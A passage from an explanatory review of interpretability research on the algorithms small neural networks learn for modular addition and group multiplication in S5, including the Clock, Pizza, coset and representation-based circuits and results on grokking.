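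He and colleagues then worked out what such a network computes when its neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly. The right answer gets the highest logit, but 2a and 2b also get smaller peaks. For 3 + 6 modulo 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for 9 (the right answer), 4.75 for 6 and 12, and −1 for the rest. The false peaks come from a factor of cos²(ω(a − b)/2), the square of the Pizza's extra factor.

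A further experiment connects these networks to the Pizza algorithm. He and colleagues trained the networks with ReLU, then replaced it with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The trained weights evidently depend on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the absolute value does.

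The network grokked when trained on 75% of the table with weight decay. While it was memorising, its neurons already contained a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones, which weight decay later removed. The test loss fell sharply while the weight norm was still growing, another case that *Omnigrok*'s account of a shrinking norm does not cover.

### An approximate Chinese remainder scheme

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's solution are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under smaller moduli. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder selects a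 set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Modulo 7, a wave of frequency 1 that peaks at 2 is positive for 1, 2 and 3. A wave of frequency 2 that peaks at 2 is positive for 2, 5 and 6, because the numbers follow the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 around that circle. Only 2 belongs to both groups. A network finds the overlap by adding the waves, so the number with the largest sum gets the highest logit.

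They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds their waves with equal weight. With probability at least q, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, δ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus a hundred times as large needs no more than eight. The calculation uses the Clock's logits, which lack the factor that weakens the Pizza's, so a Pizza network may need more frequencies.

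McCracken and colleagues tested more network designs than any earlier study of the question. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, with and without constant attention, on prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, simple waves of the form cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂) described the inputs to most neurons well. Replacing the neurons with these fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the calculation suggests.

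MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding were the one exception to that pattern. They learned about p/2 frequencies, as in Gromov's solution. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and the theory of He and colleagues does not explain it either.

The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use exact cosets when the modulus has factors. On addition modulo 66, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But networks trained on composite moduli often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that don't give exact cosets, whereas a network using remainders would need several that do.

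The empirical case rests mostly on the finding that the neurons are simple waves. The approximate cosets follow almost automatically, because any wave is positive on one stretch of its circle. The wave pattern could have failed in some network designs but largely held, which is good evidence for weak universality. But the description leaves out which frequencies a network uses, how it multiplies, and for which sums its confidence is lowest. Zhong and colleagues showed that the last two can differ between networks, so their result still holds as a finding about procedures. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the scheme also covers other groups, but that is a separate question.

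### Does the Clock exist?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the pattern formed by each group's inputs. If each neuron uses the same phase for a and b, this pattern is a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints fill. If the two phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which here takes four dimensions to describe.

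Networks with ordinary attention showed the disc, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases differed only slightly between those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, though the difference was statistically significant. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, formed the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality because flattening the torus produces the disc.

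The shared disc is good evidence that Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than their names suggest. But it does not by itself explain why their logits depend so differently on a − b, so the networks may still differ in later steps. Nanda and colleagues also found that two of the four attention heads in their transformer computed products of waves, as the Clock requires. Their evidence from individual neurons is less decisive, because they measured the neurons after the ReLU, which can itself turn a sum of waves into products.

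### Are the networks at the same stage?

Comparing two networks can also mislead if only one has finished reorganising. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) tested how much a common measurement, the effective rank of the embedding, changes after a network groks. Effective rank indicates how many directions the embedding mainly uses. In MLPs trained on modular arithmetic, it was three to five times as large at the moment of grokking as after long further training. In transformers, it was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the later value.

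In one case, Truong held the weight norms of two MLPs at values 5% apart. Their effective ranks were about 46 and 48 when they grokked. Afterwards, the first network's rank stayed at about 42 and it never generalised fully, while the second network's rank fell to 12. Each frequency takes up two directions, so a researcher who assumed that all frequencies were equally strong would have counted about 24 in the second network when it grokked and six later.

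How much of the fall in rank happens after grokking depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall had happened by the time the network grokked. When layer normalisation was added and nothing else changed, 25% had. Two architectures measured when they first reach high accuracy could therefore look different even if they end up with similar embeddings. Training for longer doesn't always prevent this, because in some MLPs the rank levelled off and then fell again much later.

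Truong does not accuse any published study of this error. Not every measurement changes late. In work by Sivasankar that Truong cites, a measure of how well a network's periodic components are synchronised settled 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. The frequencies may therefore be in place while the rest of the embedding is still shrinking.

This problem is unlikely to affect the analysis by Nanda and colleagues, who trained for 40,000 steps, long past the end of the transition. The comparison of Clocks and Pizzas is more vulnerable because Zhong and colleagues selected networks that reached 100% validation accuracy, which does not guarantee that their embeddings had settled. They also suspect that their Pizza network first formed extra circles to handle numbers on opposite sides, and that weight decay later made these circles nearly irrelevant to its answers. If so, the number of circles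 a network appears to use depends partly on when in training researchers examine it.

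## Do different networks learn the same algorithm for group multiplication?

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks called group multiplication. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

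In S5, the order in which permutations are combined matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. Groups in which order makes no difference, such as modular addition, are called abelian. A method that relies on adding angles cannot handle S5 without modification, so researchers can use S5 to test whether networks share a more general method.

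### Group elements as matrices

A representation assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to each group element g, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For modular addition, ρ(a) can be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates a point by the angle ωa, and each frequency ω gives a different representation. For S5, the obvious choice is the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges five coordinates. All these matrices leave the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing it leaves the four-dimensional standard representation.

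Representations that cannot be split are called irreducible. Every finite group has a fixed list of them, and S5 has seven. The trivial representation assigns 1 to everything. The sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The other five are the standard representation and its product with the sign representation, both four-dimensional, two of dimension five, and one of dimension six.

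Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices to multiply in any finite group:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

When c is the right answer, step 3 produces the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With rotation matrices, the logit is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)), so the circle algorithm for modular addition is a special case. With the standard representation of S5, the logit is one less than the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place. It is 4 for the right answer, 2 for an answer that differs from it by one swap, and −1 for an answer that puts every object in a different place.

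### Evidence for the matrix algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons that had grokked multiplication in the group S5. Its logits followed the traces of two representations, the standard and the sign, which together explained 85% of the logits' variation. Keeping only that part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of the 120 available directions, which is the number these two representations need. Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, 7 were used for the sign, and 2 never switched on.

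The multiplication step was the least secure part of the explanation. Deleting the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs did raise the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. But ρ(ab) made up only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons. Most of the rest reflected a or b alone, and 12% reflected none of these. The researchers worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply single numbers (1 × 1 matrices), but not 4 × 4 matrices.

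They then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. All the networks learned the same family of features, but they used different representations. In 50 further runs on S5, most networks learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard. Some learned the other four-dimensional representation or one of the five-dimensional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. Networks usually learned the sign first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of dimension.

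Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks learn circuits from a shared family, and contradicts strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuit.

### The same networks explained by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same network architecture on S5 and on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects, and found a different algorithm. It uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups.

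Four objects can be rearranged in 24 ways. Six of these rearrangements leave object 4 in the fourth place, and combining any two of the six gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup. Swapping the first and fourth places after each of the six gives the six rearrangements that put object 4 first, which form a coset of the subgroup. There are four such cosets, one for each place where object 4 can end up. Making the swap before each of the six instead gives a second kind of coset, which contains all the rearrangements that put object 1 in the fourth place. The two kinds are called left and right cosets.

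Suppose a neuron in an S5 network has to detect whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move an object from place 1 to place 5. They do if the first moves the object to the place from which the second moves an object to place 5. The neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places for the first rearrangement and the opposite values for the second, so that the two values add up to zero exactly when the places match. Each value depends only on which coset the rearrangement belongs to.

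A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Together they output zero only for a match. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and final place occur is enough to identify the answer, so the network never has to multiply matrices.

In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. They then altered the S5 networks to test the proposed circuit:

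| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% |

All of this fits the coset circuit. The absolute value also lowered the loss, as expected if it acts like two opposite neurons combined. But the tests are less decisive than they seem. A network that multiplied matrices would also fail if its inputs were swapped, because order matters in S5. And the absolute value also works in networks trained on addition modulo 23, a group whose only subgroups are itself and the identity.

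The stronger challenge to the earlier paper concerns its evidence. Stander and colleagues argue that the match between logits and traces fits either algorithm. For example, the trace of the standard representation counts the objects that two rearrangements put in the same place, and a network that counts shared cosets gets the same number, apart from a constant. The deletion experiments also fit both algorithms. The remaining evidence was the finding that networks look up matrices and multiply them, but Stander and colleagues could reproduce neither step except for the sign representation.

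They also found that the two descriptions sometimes classify circuits differently. Circuits based on one subgroup of S5, equivalent to the ten symmetries of a pentagon, appeared in one representation in some runs and in another in other runs. The matrix account treats these as different circuits, although they behave identically. Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm therefore depends partly on which account a researcher uses.

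### A combined explanation, tested by proof

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of a representation can act on some small sets of vectors by only rearranging them. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For that of S4, the group of permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

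In the proposed circuit, there is a neuron for every pair of vectors u and v from the set. It adds

−(u · ρ(c)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(a)t − t · ρ(b)v)

to the logit of each answer c, where t is a fixed vector shared by all the neurons. Summed over all pairs, the logit depends only on h = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. For the five vectors of the standard representation, scaled to length 1, the sum simplifies to

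S/4 − (5/4) × (sum over v of ReLU(t · (ρ(h)v − v))),

where S is the same for every answer. If c is correct, no vector moves and the logit is S/4. Any other answer moves some of the vectors, and except for special choices of t, at least one of the moves lowers the logit.

In this circuit, each neuron uses a single representation and is constant on cosets, which are the properties both earlier teams had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any input weight pattern with both properties must have the form found in their circuit. They also explained why networks learn the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by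 how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them.

To test the explanation, they wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far its correct logits exceed the others and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. An input pair counts as correct only if the first number is larger than the second. A wrong explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy too low but never too high. With a good explanation, the program should be able to prove high accuracy faster than by checking every pair.

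Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, so the average guarantee was only 50.4%. A similar program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the choices made in turning it into a program may have been too cautious. It does show that the explanation leaves a lot open, including the output weights, which it only requires to be smaller for some answers than for others.

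Inspection showed that the new explanation was also wrong for 45% of the networks. Some had no single shared vector t, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Those without a single shared vector had higher losses and larger weight norms, so they may have converged to a poorer solution. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They also repeated the causal tests of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset circuit, and found effects in the same direction as the original tests.

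These results make the evidence for weak universality less convincing. All 100 networks had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so by either of the earlier descriptions they had all learned the same algorithm. By the more exact description, only about half had. Two explanations can fit the same weights, and a vague one fits more networks because it specifies less. A claim that networks share an algorithm is therefore weaker when the algorithm is described vaguely.

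### Why neurons settle on one representation

All three accounts agree that each neuron uses a single representation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived this result in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* from the tendency of lightly regularised training to favour a large margin relative to the size of the weights.

In modular addition, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the neuron's two sets of input weights and in its output weights, so the sum is larger when the neuron concentrates its weights on one frequency. If it divides them equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2 of its former value and each product to about 0.35, so the total is about 71% of what one frequency would give.

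The theorem for other groups covers networks whose neurons square their inputs. It requires the group's irreducible representations to be real and their traces to satisfy a further condition. S5 meets both requirements. If such a network has the largest possible margin on the full multiplication table, each neuron uses one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears in at least one neuron. The norm on the weights is again an unusual one, the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the neurons' individual norms. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network on S5 with a penalty on this norm, the margin approached the predicted maximum and each neuron came to use one representation.

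Most of the ReLU networks learned only two representations of S5, which does not match the second half of the theorem. One reason may be their size, since the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for S5 and the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed had 128. The theorem also describes the best possible solution but does not show that training reaches it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analysed training itself, again for neurons that square their inputs. They proved that in an idealised early phase of training on the full table, each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single representation (or a complex-conjugate pair). Its weights also take a simple form, determined by one vector on each side of the matrix ρ(g). The neurons of Wu and colleagues have this form too, although the theorem doesn't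 require the vectors to come from a small set, as theirs do. As with frequencies in modular addition, the random starting weights determine which representation a neuron learns. In experiments, more neurons learned high-dimensional representations, which cover more directions and so usually have a larger share of the starting weights.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion for networks that start from extremely small weights and multiply a sequence of k elements. These networks learn one representation at a time, in order of a score that can be calculated beforehand, highest first. When each element is an arbitrary symbol, the score of a real representation of dimension n is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the networks learn low-dimensional representations first. A four-dimensional representation scores half as much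 as a one-dimensional one when k = 2, and a sixteenth as much when k = 5.

Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality, and suggest that Chughtai and colleagues missed it because the effect is weak for two elements. The claim concerns the order of learning under restrictive conditions. The theorem also requires the scores to differ. The two four-dimensional representations of S5 have the same score when the inputs are arbitrary symbols, so the theorem can't be used to predict which of them a network will learn first.

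### Longer expressions and tables that are not groups

Networks can also learn more complicated operations on groups. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on words, which are expressions such as aba⁻¹. With enough neurons, the networks learned every word and group in the study, and they often grokked. For a word with eleven factors in a group of 32 elements, networks trained on half the table reached a median test accuracy of 99.6%.

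Their explanation starts from a three-dimensional table whose entry at (a, b, c) is 1 if c is the correct answer for a and b, and 0 otherwise. The rank of this table is the smallest number of simple products, each a function of a times a function of b times a function of c, that add up to it. For many words the rank is far below the maximum, so a network with limited width can represent the operation. For plain multiplication, finding the rank amounts to finding the fewest multiplications of numbers needed to multiply two matrices. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough for two 2 × 2 matrices, one fewer than the standard method uses.

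Shutman and colleagues checked this in a model whose neurons multiply pairs of values directly. In the small dimensions where the minimum is known, training often found it. Networks with such neurons can evidently learn to multiply matrices efficiently. This lends some support to the original matrix-algorithm explanation, but it doesn't show that ReLU networks multiply matrices in the same way.

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked which tables a network can complete. A Latin square is a table with each symbol exactly once in every row and column. Every group's multiplication table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares do not come from groups. They considered all the networks that fit the training entries by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weight norm. For abelian groups, they proved that even the worst of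 these networks approaches perfect accuracy as the table grows, whatever fixed share of entries it trains on. For a random Latin square, no learning method can reach a fixed level of accuracy, because too many squares agree with the known entries.

Experiments on tables of size 97 agreed with the theory. After random relabelling of the rows, columns and answers of the addition table, all 30 networks still generalised. All 24 networks trained on irregular Latin squares fitted their training entries but ended with test accuracy below 0.2%.

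The theorem for abelian groups concerns only the answers, so the smallest-norm networks may still compute them differently. Gu and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to non-abelian groups such as S5.

### Predicting the final subspace before training

The accounts of S5 networks so far relied on examining them after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, instead calculated from the multiplication table where the embeddings should end up. They required the set of representations to distinguish all the group's elements and the embeddings to have room for every entry of the matrices. The sign representation fails the first test because it assigns the same number to all 60 even permutations. For S5, each of the smallest sets that pass contains only one representation, either of the two four-dimensional ones, which takes up 16 of the 120 possible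 directions.

Networks normally took a median of 64,050 steps to grok S5. When the researchers confined the embeddings and output weights to one of the predicted subspaces, the median fell to 150 steps, and the networks generalised before they finished fitting the training data. Networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace could not fit the training data. A network limited to the sign representation cannot exceed an accuracy of about one in 60, and the trained networks came close to that limit.

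Unrestricted networks also moved towards the predicted subspace. The share of their embeddings' squared size lying in it rose from about 13% at the start to a median of 90.5% at the end. To test whether this movement affects the delay, Jeong and colleagues paused training at step 5,000 and turned the embeddings towards the subspace. The networks then generalised 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.1 times after an equally large turn towards a random subspace. But eight of the 20 unrestricted networks generalised fully even though they ended with only 33–57% of their embeddings in the subspace.

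All 20 networks learned the same four-dimensional representation, the one that the coset circuit uses. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, but the reason may be that a complete circuit for the other representation needs four times as many neurons, according to Wu and colleagues' counts. Raising the other representation's share of the starting embeddings from 13% to 18% made the networks learn it instead in all five runs. Predicting the subspace doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because matrix multiplication, the coset circuit and the combined circuit can all operate on the same 16 directions.
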